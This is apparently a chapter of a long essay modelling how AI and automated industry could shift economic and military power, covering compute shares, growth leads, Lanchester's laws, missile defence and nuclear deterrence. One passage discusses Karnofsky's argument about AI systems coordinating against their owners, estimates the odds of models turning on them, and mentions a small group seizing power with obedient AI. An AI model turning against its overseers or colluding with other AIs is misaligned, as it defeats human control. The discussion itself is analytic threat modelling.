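Suppose that the running case's 20 million minds are the only ones in the world. They could all belong to one developer or state, or four rival blocs could have 5 million each, or 200 countries could have 100,000 each. In bookkeeping, an owner with a quarter of the minds gets about a quarter of the work done. In research, an owner with a small share does better than that. If λ is 0.5 and all owners keep their results secret, research output depends on the square root of the number of minds:

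| Distribution | Minds per owner | Research per owner, compared with a single owner's |
|---|---|---|
| One developer or state | 20 million | 100% |
| Four equal blocs | 5 million | 50% |
| 200 equal countries | 100,000 | 7% |

A bloc with four times as many minds as its rival would do only twice as much research. The four blocs would also spend much of their time discovering the same things. If they published their results, each bloc could use the others' results as well as its own.

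Forethought's work-in-progress note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. The project's board would decide whose instructions the AI follows, and a large enough jump in AI ability could give the project what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government has far more force and can take control of it. If one government ran the project, other states could check it by threatening to withhold parts that chip factories need unless it shared the AI model. A coalition of governments would be harder for other states to check, since it could include the whole chip supply chain, but its members could restrain one another. The note suggests giving those members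 fixed votes, because with one vote per person, a country could take over by adding digital citizens.

If there are a few blocs, each has reason to fear that another will pull ahead. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that if nobody knows who will win, each bloc would probably dislike being helpless more than it would like having helpless rivals. All of them could then gain from a deal that keeps any of them from becoming helpless. He thinks a deal is more likely if they negotiate it and set up ways to verify it before any bloc sees a chance of winning.

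Wide access can mean renting AI minds or having the means to run them. If people in 200 countries rent minds from one American company, the company or its government can raise the price, change what the minds will do or cut a country off. A country avoids that risk only if it has its own chips and its own copy of the model. Even equal access wouldn't lead to equal use, because robots would go first to countries with high wages. The $30,000 robot that pays for itself in six weeks by doing work worth $30 an hour would need 3.4 years of continuous work to do so where labour costs $1 an hour.

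### Who owns the chips and makes the robots

The United States has most of the chips. In May 2025 it had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's data on chip owners and puts China's share, measured by power consumption, at around 11%. For 2031 it assumes 15% for China, 5% for Europe and 11% for other countries, which leaves 69% for the United States.

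Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, so these five had roughly 14 million. They rent out much of this compute, and Epoch AI notes that the share used by the leading AI developers may become much larger within a few years.

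Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, and mostly outside the United States. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of AI compute and that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Huawei has a small but growing share. A country can't keep a large share of the world's chips for long without access to new ones. According to Stanford HAI, world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. If the United States received no new chips while production continued at that pace, its share would fall from 75% to under 40% in seven months and under 20% in fourteen. With the nine-month doubling time in Epoch's figures, the same declines would take nine and eighteen months.

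China leads in robots. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) counts 2,027,000 industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, about twice as many as three years earlier. China installed 295,000 robots that year, 54% of the world total, while the Americas installed 9%, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). IFR estimates that China installed about ten times as many robots as the United States in 2025.

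Those figures count the robots that each country uses. China probably makes a smaller share of the world's robots than it uses, because it still imports many. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* says that Chinese companies supplied 57% of the robots installed in China in 2024, up from 30% in 2020. The 2024 share was about 168,000 robots, or 31% of new installations worldwide, not counting exports. Chinese manufacturers also accounted for about 80% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025.

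### What a lead is worth

Suppose that two countries of equal size grow at the same rate g, but one starts t years earlier. Once both are growing, the first country's output stays e^(gt) times the second's. A one-year lead is then worth:

At Binder's rate of 0.59 a year: e^0.59 ≈ 1.8

At Shulman's twelve doublings a year: 2^12 = 4,096

| Length of lead | 0.32 a year (Binder, after consumption) | 0.59 a year | One doubling every six months | One doubling a month |
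|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.8 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 2 years | 1.9 | 3.3 | 16 | 17 million |

The largest of these leads couldn't occur on Earth. A country that now uses a quarter of the world's energy would reach Shulman's whole budget of 10^16 watts after about 11 doublings, and any further growth would have to happen in space.

How much industry each country starts with also matters. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year, a country that starts with a tenth of its rival's industry needs a lead of 3.9 years to draw level, so a lead of a year or two in AI would not make up for a tenfold disadvantage in robots. If industry doubled every month, the country would need a lead of only a little over three months.

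A country can also pull ahead without a head start if it consumes less. Suppose that two equal economies could each grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. After two years, the ratio between them is:

e^(0.8 × 2) / e^(0.4 × 2) ≈ 2.2

After five years it is 7.4. High reinvestment can also make up for a late start. If the country that reinvests half had started a year earlier, the one that reinvests more would catch up one year after its own start.

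In their podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken roughly 30 years to double their output, so the figure makes sense if the extra output comes from better technology. If a country instead doubled its output by building a second copy of every factory, it would have twice as many tanks, but the tanks would be no more advanced.

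### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

Equal exponential growth wouldn't give any country this advantage. If the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Under superexponential growth, however, the growth rate rises as an economy gets larger. In Davidson's illustration, an economy with initial output Y₀ follows this path:

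Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

In this model, an economy's growth rate at any moment is k × Y, where Y is its output and k is a constant, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.1 and two economies that don't trade have outputs of 3 and 2. At first they grow at rates of 30% and 20% a year. Three years later their outputs are 30 and 5, and the larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%.

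The formula gives infinite output after a finite time, so it can only describe growth up to some physical limit. It also assumes very strong acceleration, with the growth rate doubling whenever output doubles. At the learning rate that Davidson and Hadshar consider typical for robots, the growth rate doubles only once for every three doublings of output. The table gives the larger bloc's share under both assumptions when world output has grown 10-fold and 500-fold.

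| Starting share | Davidson's formula, 10-fold | 500-fold | Slower acceleration, 10-fold | 500-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 98% | 52% | 58% |
| 60% | 89% | 99.8% | 70% | 93% |
| 70% | 95% | 99.9% | 84% | 98% |

In Davidson's formula, even the smallest initial majority leads to near-total dominance. With slower acceleration, a bloc that starts with 51% would have only 58% when the world reached Shulman's energy budget. To dominate, it would need a clear majority at the start or better technology than everyone else.

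### What trade and copying would change

Countries that trade with one another grow together. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so it couldn't outgrow the countries producing the other 75% if they traded among themselves and had the same technology. Davidson concludes that the leader must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

He thinks AI could bring the United States to that point, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The US share can't rise eightfold from 25%, so the comparison only works for the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's. An eightfold rise would take that ratio from 1:3 to 8:3, which is 73% of world output. But Britain's rise took generations and began from a much smaller share. The United States and its allies already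 produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could start sooner.

No country makes everything it needs to grow, and chips are the clearest example. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. Recovery would take about 22 months at a growth rate of 0.59 a year, but only seven weeks if output doubled every month. But the losses might be unequal. If Taiwan and the Netherlands stopped selling to the United States, it would lose most of its new chips, while they would lose access to American AI. Davidson thinks the leading country could instead reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to negotiate terms that preserve its lead.

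He finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Copying an invention is easier than making it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the last century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks that even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance improved with more inference compute, made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can train their own models on the output of a model they rent, and engineers can take a robot apart to see how it works.

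The leading country's own companies would do much to spread its technology. AI minds are most valuable where they have workers and factories to direct, and most workers and factories are outside any one country. In Davidson's example, American AI shows German workers how to build new robots in a German factory. The American companies might take most of the profit, but the robots and the factories that make the next generation would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that increase US GDP, and American companies might lose the business to Chinese ones.

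Davidson therefore thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power could also do it, using obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy.

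Members of such a bloc would have to worry that it could later split and leave them behind. If 51 of 100 equal owners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

A single company would find it easier to keep its technology secret, but it would start with much less capital. Davidson imagines a company that has a monopoly on advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If a competitor will catch up in nine months, the company's capital has to double every month to reach $512 trillion in time. At one doubling a year, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital did not grow. Davidson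 estimated that capital would double about once a year just after AGI, so he thought the company was unlikely to succeed. He later considered success more likely, because the company might have far more advanced AI by then.

### Whether the leader could keep its secrets

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied to Davidson that leaks, spying and copying happen at human speed. If one country's technology advances 100 times as fast as today, and foreign engineers still need months to take a product apart and learn how to make it, their version will be obsolete before they finish. Kokotajlo also expects leaks and spying to become rarer once AI does the research, because hardly anyone will know the secrets, a human spy won't be able to join the team, and the AI systems will be easier to keep quiet than thousands of employees.

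Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought technology spreads much more through sales and publications. He also expected other countries to have advanced AI of their own or to rent it from the leader, in which case AI should speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo had been imagining rivals with nothing comparable for at least several months.

They also disagreed about how much bargaining power other companies would have. Davidson argued that ASML, with its monopoly on lithography machines, could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months for a second AI developer to make an offer. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML or pay its suppliers to switch sides.

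Both disputes depend on how long the leader's monopoly on advanced AI lasts and how fast industry grows during that time. With a six-month lead, the leader's industry would be 1.3 times as large as a follower's at Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year, and 64 times as large if industry doubled every month. ASML could safely wait at the slower rate, and other countries would have time to copy the technology. Kokotajlo's conclusion is hard to avoid at the faster rate unless the leader sells its technology.

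### Claims on the oceans and space

Shulman points out that once machines do all the work, natural resources become the main limit on growth. A country's power would then depend less on its people and more on how much land, sunlight and metal it controls. Russia, for instance, has about 11% of the world's land but less than 2% of its people. Much larger resources have no owner. Most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth falls on the oceans, which are largely international waters, and almost all of the Sun's energy misses the Earth.

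This could make a temporary lead permanent. At one doubling a month, a country with a one-year lead might have robots on the Moon and all the asteroids before its rivals could follow. The rivals would eventually have equally good technology, but the leader would already occupy the best places and have far more industry to defend them.

Davidson is less certain that a race for space would increase the leader's share. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system, especially if other countries understood what they stood to lose. But even a proportional division would preserve the leader's share. A country with 90% of world output would eventually run out of technology to discover, and the others would then catch up unless it had already taken 90% of the solar system.

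A podcast from Forethought discusses advantages that could give the first country more than its proportional share. Good orbits are scarce, an early start allows more rounds of trial and error, and machines made in space don't have to be launched from Earth. The podcast also covers whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 offers some protection by forbidding states to claim territory in space, including by use or occupation. (The phrase "common heritage" of mankind, which Shulman attributes to this treaty, comes from the 1979 Moon Agreement, which no major space power has ratified.) But the treaty lets owners keep whatever they launch. A country could cover an asteroid with robots without claiming the asteroid, and nobody else would have a right to remove them. The law of the sea similarly forbids claims to the high seas but allows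 states to build installations there.

Distance is a greater obstacle to a country with a short lead. NASA's Dawn spacecraft took almost four years to reach the asteroid Vesta. Even if better rockets cut the journey to a year, a leader with a one-year head start would arrive just as its rivals launched. Its robots would then have to mine and refine metal and make their own chips, or wait for supplies. The Moon is about three days away, so a short lead would be worth more there.

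Other countries could also demand a share before the race began. Shulman suggests that they could divide the right to release heat on Earth by population, past economic output or a mix of the two, and give each existing state a share of space. Quotas based on population would favour India and China, while those based on past output would favour the United States and Europe.

### Whether authoritarian states would grow faster

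Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in industrial growth, so that one could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. Such an advantage is plausible, partly because an authoritarian government can hold down consumption and approve a power station without years of hearings and lawsuits.

China invests about 40% of its output, roughly twice the American share. If both economies could grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output, these shares would give growth rates of 0.32 and 0.16, ignoring wear. After five years, the ratio of China's output to American output would have risen by a factor of 2.2. Construction delays could have an even larger effect. In Binder's model, an average delay of two years for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.48.

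Democracies can also adopt the same policies. During the Second World War, the United States stopped making civilian cars and spent about two-fifths of its output on the war. Grilo's summary of an interview with Binder includes the argument that competition makes limits on growth hard to sustain, so a democracy that saw a rival pulling ahead might well cut its consumption.

High investment also isn't always useful. The Soviet Union invested heavily for decades while its growth slowed, partly because officials built things nobody needed and hid their failures. AI planners could correct many such mistakes, but only if the ruler let them report bad news. China's success is weak evidence about authoritarian government in general, since many authoritarian states have little industry. The claim is plausible for China in particular, which has both the factories and the high investment.

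### Whether many owners guarantee a balance of power

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among the many companies and governments with AI won't protect civilisation if the AI systems have goals different from people's and are willing to coordinate with each other. The danger then depends on how many AI systems there are and what they control, compared with humanity as a whole.

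This is correct if the AI systems coordinate, but having many owners could make coordination less likely. Suppose that ten owners have equal shares and that each model has a 10% chance of turning against its owner. If all ten use the same model, they have a 10% chance of all losing control at once. If they use ten models that fail independently, that chance falls to one in ten billion. The chance that at least one model turns against its owner rises to 65%, but a model that did so alone would face nine others that still obey.

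Real models are unlikely to be fully independent. The correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini suggests that systems from different companies often make similar mistakes. But shared mistakes don't imply shared goals, and even systems with the same goals would need a way to communicate and act together. Karnofsky's reply is therefore stronger when many owners run copies of one model than when they have developed their AI separately.

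Even if all AI systems obey their owners, having many owners doesn't guarantee a balance, because one of them may have most of the machines. Economists measure this by adding up the squares of the shares and dividing 1 by the result, which gives the equivalent number of equal owners. For the 2031 shares of compute assumed by Europe 2031, counting the rest of the world as one owner:

1 / (0.69² + 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.11²) ≈ 1.9

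Compute would therefore be about as concentrated as if two equal owners had all of it, and the other countries together would have less than the United States. They would have to balance American compute with things the United States lacks, such as China's robots, Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch lithography machines.

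## Estimating military power from machines and minds

Turning machines into weapons takes time, and an opponent may attack before the richer country is ready. A large lead in output can therefore produce only a small military lead, or none for a while.

### From output to usable weapons

A rough count of the weapons a country could use starts from its yearly output Y and the share m that it spends on them. Converted factories deliver nothing until a delay of d years has passed. If one weapon costs p, and a share u of the weapons are working, supplied, under command and in the right place, then T years after it starts to rearm the country can use this many:

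F = u × m × Y × (T − d) / p

The formula leaves out old stockpiles, losses and any growth in output along the way.

At Binder's growth rate, a one-year lead gives a country 1.8 times its rival's output. Suppose both spend 10% of output on the same weapon, but the leader needs 12 months to convert its factories and the rival needs 6. Eighteen months after both start, the rival has built 11% more weapons. The leader would also build fewer weapons if it spent 5% of output on them while the rival spent 10%. Neither handicap would matter much if output doubled every month, because a one-year lead would then give the leader 4,096 times its rival's output.

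The Second World War shows how much converting civilian industry can add to military production. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output each year on average. The economy grew by only about two-thirds in that time, so most of the increase came from moving workers, materials and factories out of civilian production. A country with a fast-growing economy but few arms factories could be weaker for a year or two than a slower-growing rival that has already mobilised.

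Ukraine shows that a small economy can make many weapons if they are cheap. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) reports that Ukraine, the world's 57th-largest economy, can afford to make four million drones a year. One Ukrainian company makes more than 30,000 a month, while the entire United States makes 50,000 standard 155mm artillery shells a month. The American economy is about 150 times the size of Ukraine's, so spending the same share of it on drones would produce about 600 million a year. That is at least three times what Denain and Rivière think the whole world could make by the end of 2030. The United States would run out of parts long before it ran out of money, and even Ukraine buys many of its parts from China.

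The drones' effects are harder to count. At the one-in-ten success rate that Davis uses as an illustration, four million drones a year would score about 1,100 hits a day, yet the front has moved slowly. A study by RAND, an American research organisation, found that most of the mass in Ukraine has come from artillery, and treats drones as an affordable complement in a long war.

Russia relies heavily on the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that costs about $30,000, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Exquisite and Insufficient*. It is slow, loud and fairly easy to shoot down. If defenders stopped nine out of ten, Russia would spend $300,000 for each one that got through, still less than many cruise missiles cost. But a forecast that counted every Shahed built as a target hit would overestimate the number of hits tenfold.

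### Numbers against quality

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how the numbers and the quality of two forces combine. Let one side have A units, each of which destroys a enemy units per day, and let the other have B units that each destroy b. If every unit can see and fire at any enemy unit, then:

dA/dt = −b × B

dB/dt = −a × A

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that a × A² − b × B² stays the same throughout the battle. The two sides are evenly matched when a × A² equals b × B², a result known as Lanchester's square law. Each side's size is squared because a larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

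Under his linear law, numbers count only once. It applies when fighters meet one at a time, as in a narrow pass, or when both sides fire into an area without seeing their targets. In the second case a larger force gives the enemy more to hit, so losses depend on both numbers:

dA/dt = −b × A × B

dB/dt = −a × A × B

Now the two sides are evenly matched when a × A equals b × B. An outnumbered side can draw level with this much more effectiveness per unit:

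| Outnumbered by | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 1 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 4 to 1 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 64 to 1 | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 4,096 to 1 | 4,096 times | Nearly 17 million times |

Better training or sensors might make each of a rival's units 3.2 times as effective, which under the square law could let it hold out against a country with 1.8 times its output. No improvement in conventional weapons would offset a disadvantage of 4,096 to 1 under the same law.

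*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, examines how AI would affect this trade-off. It also covers the competitions between hiding and finding, central and local command, and attack and defence in computer networks. The report suggests that the US military should use AI for mass, deception, local initiative and resilience to cyberattack.

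ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's main example. One air force has 300 advanced fighters with a nine-to-one advantage in lethality, and the other has 950 cheaper drones. By the square law:

Fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win with √92,500, or about 304, left. They lose 646 aircraft to destroy 300, which would be a good result only for an air force without pilots.

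The ninefold advantage comes from the RAND analysts' comparison of the German Me 262 jet of 1945 with the American P-51D Mustang. They think this may be about as large as an advantage over an advanced opponent can get. That seems reasonable for countries at a similar level of technology, but the comparison is weak evidence about a country whose AI has given it several decades of progress in a year or two.

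Whether the drones are good value depends on which law applies. RAND estimates, according to ScienceBlog, that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. If the same ratio held here, 950 drones would cost about two-thirds as much as 300 fighters. Under the linear law, it would take 2,700 drones to match the fighters, and they would cost nearly twice as much.

Robotic aircraft also save money in peacetime, because they need no pilot training and can sit in storage for years, like missiles. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, another RAND paper (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), argues that large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. Such systems can therefore help the smaller side too, if it builds them while its opponent keeps buying expensive weapons.

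### Where Lanchester's laws fail

The square law assumes that every unit can fire at once, which is impossible at 4,096 to 1. Suppose instead that only ten attackers can engage each defender at a time, and that fresh attackers replace those that fall. The attackers waiting their turn add endurance but no firepower, so the defenders can match the attacking force if each is about 41,000 times as effective as an attacker. That is still hopeless for most purposes, but it is about 1/400 of what the square law requires.

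Guided missiles break another assumption. Lanchester's equations describe a steady stream of fire in which each shot does a little damage, but missiles arrive in salvos, and defenders can shoot them down. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes wrote a different equation for them. If A ships each fire α accurate missiles at B ships, each defending ship can intercept y missiles, and w hits disable a ship, then one salvo disables:

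(α × A − y × B) / w

Suppose five ships attack ten, each defender can stop 4 missiles (y = 4), and 2 hits disable a ship (w = 2). If each attacker fires 8 missiles, the defenders stop all 40. If each fires 12, 20 of the 60 get through and disable all ten ships. A fleet half the size of its opponent can win this way if it finds the enemy and fires first.

Davis argues that both models hold in Ukraine, but at different distances. Drones behave like salvos, so at long range a large group of soldiers or vehicles mainly attracts attacks. Troops who have suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors can still gain from gathering to take a position, as Lanchester's square law implies, but must scatter again soon afterwards. None of these equations includes reinforcements, retreat or surrender, and studies of past battles haven't consistently supported either of Lanchester's laws.

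### When both sides build more

An arms race between two machine economies would multiply the forces on both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask whether this helps the attacker or the defender. They use a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any given investments by the two sides, and increase both investments together.

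Their model of a ground invasion has a front with N points where the attacker might strike. The defender doesn't know which it will choose, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker packs as many troops as will fit into a few points, and breaks through wherever it has at least B times as many as the defender. With ten points, B = 2, and forces measured in the number that fit at one point, two equal armies get these results:

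| Size of each army | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

Larger armies help the attacker at first, because it can exploit thinly held points. As armies keep growing, the defender fills the front, and at an army size of 5 it can hold every point against the largest force that fits there. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. France had left the Belgian border uncovered partly because of the cost, so the defence might have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

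In this model, an attacker with 4,096 times as many troops would get nobody through a full front, although under the square law it would be certain to win. The two results differ because the model has a single round. A real attacker with that many machines could send wave after wave until the defenders ran out of ammunition, or go over the front instead of through it. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern to hold in models with several rounds but say they haven't explored this in depth.

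Drone swarms might follow the same pattern. Defending drones can hover around a target, coordinate closely and attack several intruders in turn, so a defender might eventually fill the air around an aircraft carrier or a city. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. They expect larger swarms to help attackers first, which would put defenders at a disadvantage in the early years of an industrial explosion.

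It is also unclear how much such shifts would matter for peace. Tabarrok has argued that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, partly because war deaths show no long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that war deaths don't measure this balance, because they also depend on how often governments choose to fight, and a strong attacker may win quickly with few losses. In the model from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large forces to deter each other and any war between them is large. A very strong advantage for attack makes war likely, but shorter and less damaging. Between countries with nuclear weapons, however, even a short war could be devastating.

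### Shulman's argument and the Gulf War

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that an industrial explosion could give a country far more energy and materials and let it build correspondingly more weapons, with much better sensors and guidance. Weapons without human operators could also be far smaller. He imagines 100 billion drones the size of insects or mice. They would have to act on their own because no country has enough pilots and an enemy can block radio signals. With hundreds or thousands of drones per person on Earth, they could be a weapon of mass destruction, possibly with more killing power per dollar than nuclear weapons.

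A hundred billion drones is about 6,000 times the number that Denain and Rivière think manufacturers made in 2025. Yearly output would have to double 12 to 13 times to reach it, which would take 34 years at the recent pace and about a year if it doubled every month. Insect-sized drones would need much less material than today's, but they would have little range and carry very small batteries.

Shulman concludes that a war against a country one or two years behind in technology might be "no contest". As evidence that technology can have such large effects, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, where he puts the ratio of casualties at hundreds or a thousand to one. He attributes this largely to coalition weapons being guided and reliably hitting their targets, but less than a tenth of the bombs that coalition aircraft dropped were guided, although these did a large share of the damage to bridges, bunkers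 and other difficult targets.

In 1996, the political scientist Stephen Biddle attributed the Coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War, about one person in 3,000, to advanced technology combined with a large difference in skill. Iraqi units dug poor positions, posted too few lookouts and coordinated their counterattacks badly, and American technology made each of these mistakes much deadlier. In computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided their mistakes or if the Americans lost their technological advantages.

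Biddle's account supports part of Shulman's case, because AI minds could supply skill as well as guidance. But they could do this for the weaker side too. A country whose AI is a year behind would probably still have competent planners for every unit, who would know how to dig in. The Gulf War is therefore a good comparison for a war in which only one country has AI commanders, but a much weaker one for a war in which both do, even if one country's are better.

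Biddle is also sceptical about larger claims for drones and, according to Davis, doesn't think the fighting in Ukraine should transform American strategy. Davis disagrees and points to the cost of destroying a tank. One Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 small drones, which would hit 13 times even if only one in ten succeeded. This cost advantage is large, but both sides in Ukraine have it, and each often adapts to the other's innovations in less than 12 weeks.

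### Whether a lead could cancel nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons let a poorer country deter a much richer one, because even a few warheads could destroy several cities. Shulman thinks that a richer country with enough machines could overcome this deterrent. It could have thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and as many small drones to slip behind enemy lines and find and sabotage weapons before launch.

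A standard model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use makes it possible to test the first part. If an attacker fires A missiles, the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them, each interceptor succeeds with probability P, and a missile that survives hits its target with probability Q, then the expected number of hits is:

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides double their numbers, the ratio of interceptors to missiles (D/A) stays the same and twice as many missiles get through. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably favours the attacker at every scale. Interceptors can also collide with or destroy one another, so the defender can't simply pack them closely together. Shulman's scenario is different because only one side multiplies its numbers. Each extra interceptor per missile then cuts the number of missiles that get through by the same proportion as the one before.

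The number of interceptors per missile depends on the lead in output. Davis says that American industry has usually spent twice as much on an interceptor as on an offensive missile. Suppose that the leader and its rival spend the same share of output on these weapons, that P is 0.5, and that every missile that gets through hits its target. If the rival fires 1,000 missiles with one warhead each:

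| Leader's output, compared with the rival's | Interceptors per missile | Warheads that get through | With 99 perfect decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 0.9 | 550 | 996 |
| 4 times | 2 | 250 | 990 |
| 64 times | 32 | Almost none | 840 |
| 4,096 times | 2,048 | Almost none | Almost none |

Shulman's thousands of interceptors per missile therefore require either an advantage of several thousandfold or interceptors that cost far less than missiles. At Binder's growth rate, a 4,096-fold advantage would take a 14-year lead. Assuming that decoys are perfect and cost nothing is generous to the rival, but it shows that a 64-fold advantage might not be enough.

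The leader wouldn't be safe even in the case shown in the bottom row. The model assumes that interceptors fail independently, but copies of the same interceptor probably share weaknesses. If 1% of the warheads had some feature that defeated every interceptor, ten would get through however many interceptors the leader built. The rival could also look for ways to deliver warheads without missiles.

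The leader could avoid this problem by disarming the rival before it fires, but would have to find nearly all of the rival's weapons. Suppose the rival has 100 mobile launchers and the leader has a 99% chance of finding and disabling each one. If these chances are independent, the leader gets all 100 only 37% of the time. At 99.9% each, it succeeds 90% of the time, with a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation.

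Submarines are even harder to find. If a small underwater drone could hear a quiet submarine 3 kilometres away, covering the oceans' 361 million square kilometres would take about 13 million drones. World output of flying drones is already higher than this, so the number needed would not rule out such a network after industry had doubled a few times. But the drones would need power for months at sea, and radio waves barely travel through seawater, so a drone that heard something would have trouble reporting it. The submarine's owner could also deploy noisy decoys and destroy the drones, and a single submarine that escaped could carry dozens of warheads.

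AI would also help the side trying to hide its forces. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that direct decoys, send false radio traffic and move forces while no satellite is overhead. The report argues that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have, and that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. The first argument is stronger, because computers often find good enough answers to NP-hard problems, although a disarming strike would need an almost perfect one.

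Timing may be the largest obstacle. A rival that expects to be helpless in six months still has working missiles today. It could threaten to use them unless the leader stops its build-up or shares its technology, attack the leader's data centres with conventional weapons, or prepare to launch at the first sign of attack. The leader would have to keep its build-up secret or persuade the rival that it was harmless. Either would be difficult if the leader's economy were doubling every month.

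Leaders would also have little time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the last century's history happens ten times as fast and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. A very large lead could eventually undermine deterrence, but the months or years before it did would be unusually dangerous for both sides.

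### Dispersed forces and concentrated data centres

A force of many small units survives attack better than a force of a few large ones, because each enemy weapon destroys less of it. Small units also make the enemy spend more on finding and hitting them. Davis compares Houthi drones that cost $2,000 to $20,000 with an American SM-3 interceptor that costs more than $15 million. This comparison exaggerates the cost gap, since the SM-3 is designed to stop ballistic missiles. Ukraine now rams drones with other drones that cost a small fraction of the price of a missile.

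But each dispersed unit needs energy, ammunition, repairs and orders. Armies that use drones still need as many people as before, because drones require handlers, mechanics and recovery teams. Davis observes that AI can replace a lawyer more easily than a mechanic. In a fully automated force, robots would do these jobs, so the parts shortages that limit robot production would also limit repair crews.

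Getting orders to small machines is a particular problem, because they can't run an AI mind on board for long. Davis calculates that a drone could lift an H100 chip and a spare battery but could run the chip for only about ten seconds. That looks too pessimistic, because a battery storing 100 watt-hours would run a 700-watt chip for nearly nine minutes. Most missions last longer than that, though, and the drone also needs power to fly. Small models on board can already recognise and track a vehicle, but an AI mind elsewhere would have to do the planning and send orders over a link that the enemy can jam. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which limits where they can go.

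More thinking capacity at headquarters wouldn't remove the need for local decisions. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report predicts that armies will keep the present mix, in which senior commanders set goals and local units decide how to meet them. Each level knows things the other doesn't, and thinking faster doesn't help them share that knowledge when radios are jammed.

The minds are much easier to find than the drones they direct. The running case's 20 million chips need 22 gigawatts, so they would fill 22 data centres that each drew one gigawatt. Destroying one would remove about 900,000 minds at the central estimate. Satellites can see buildings of this size, along with their cooling equipment and power lines, and an enemy could cut off several at once by attacking the grid.

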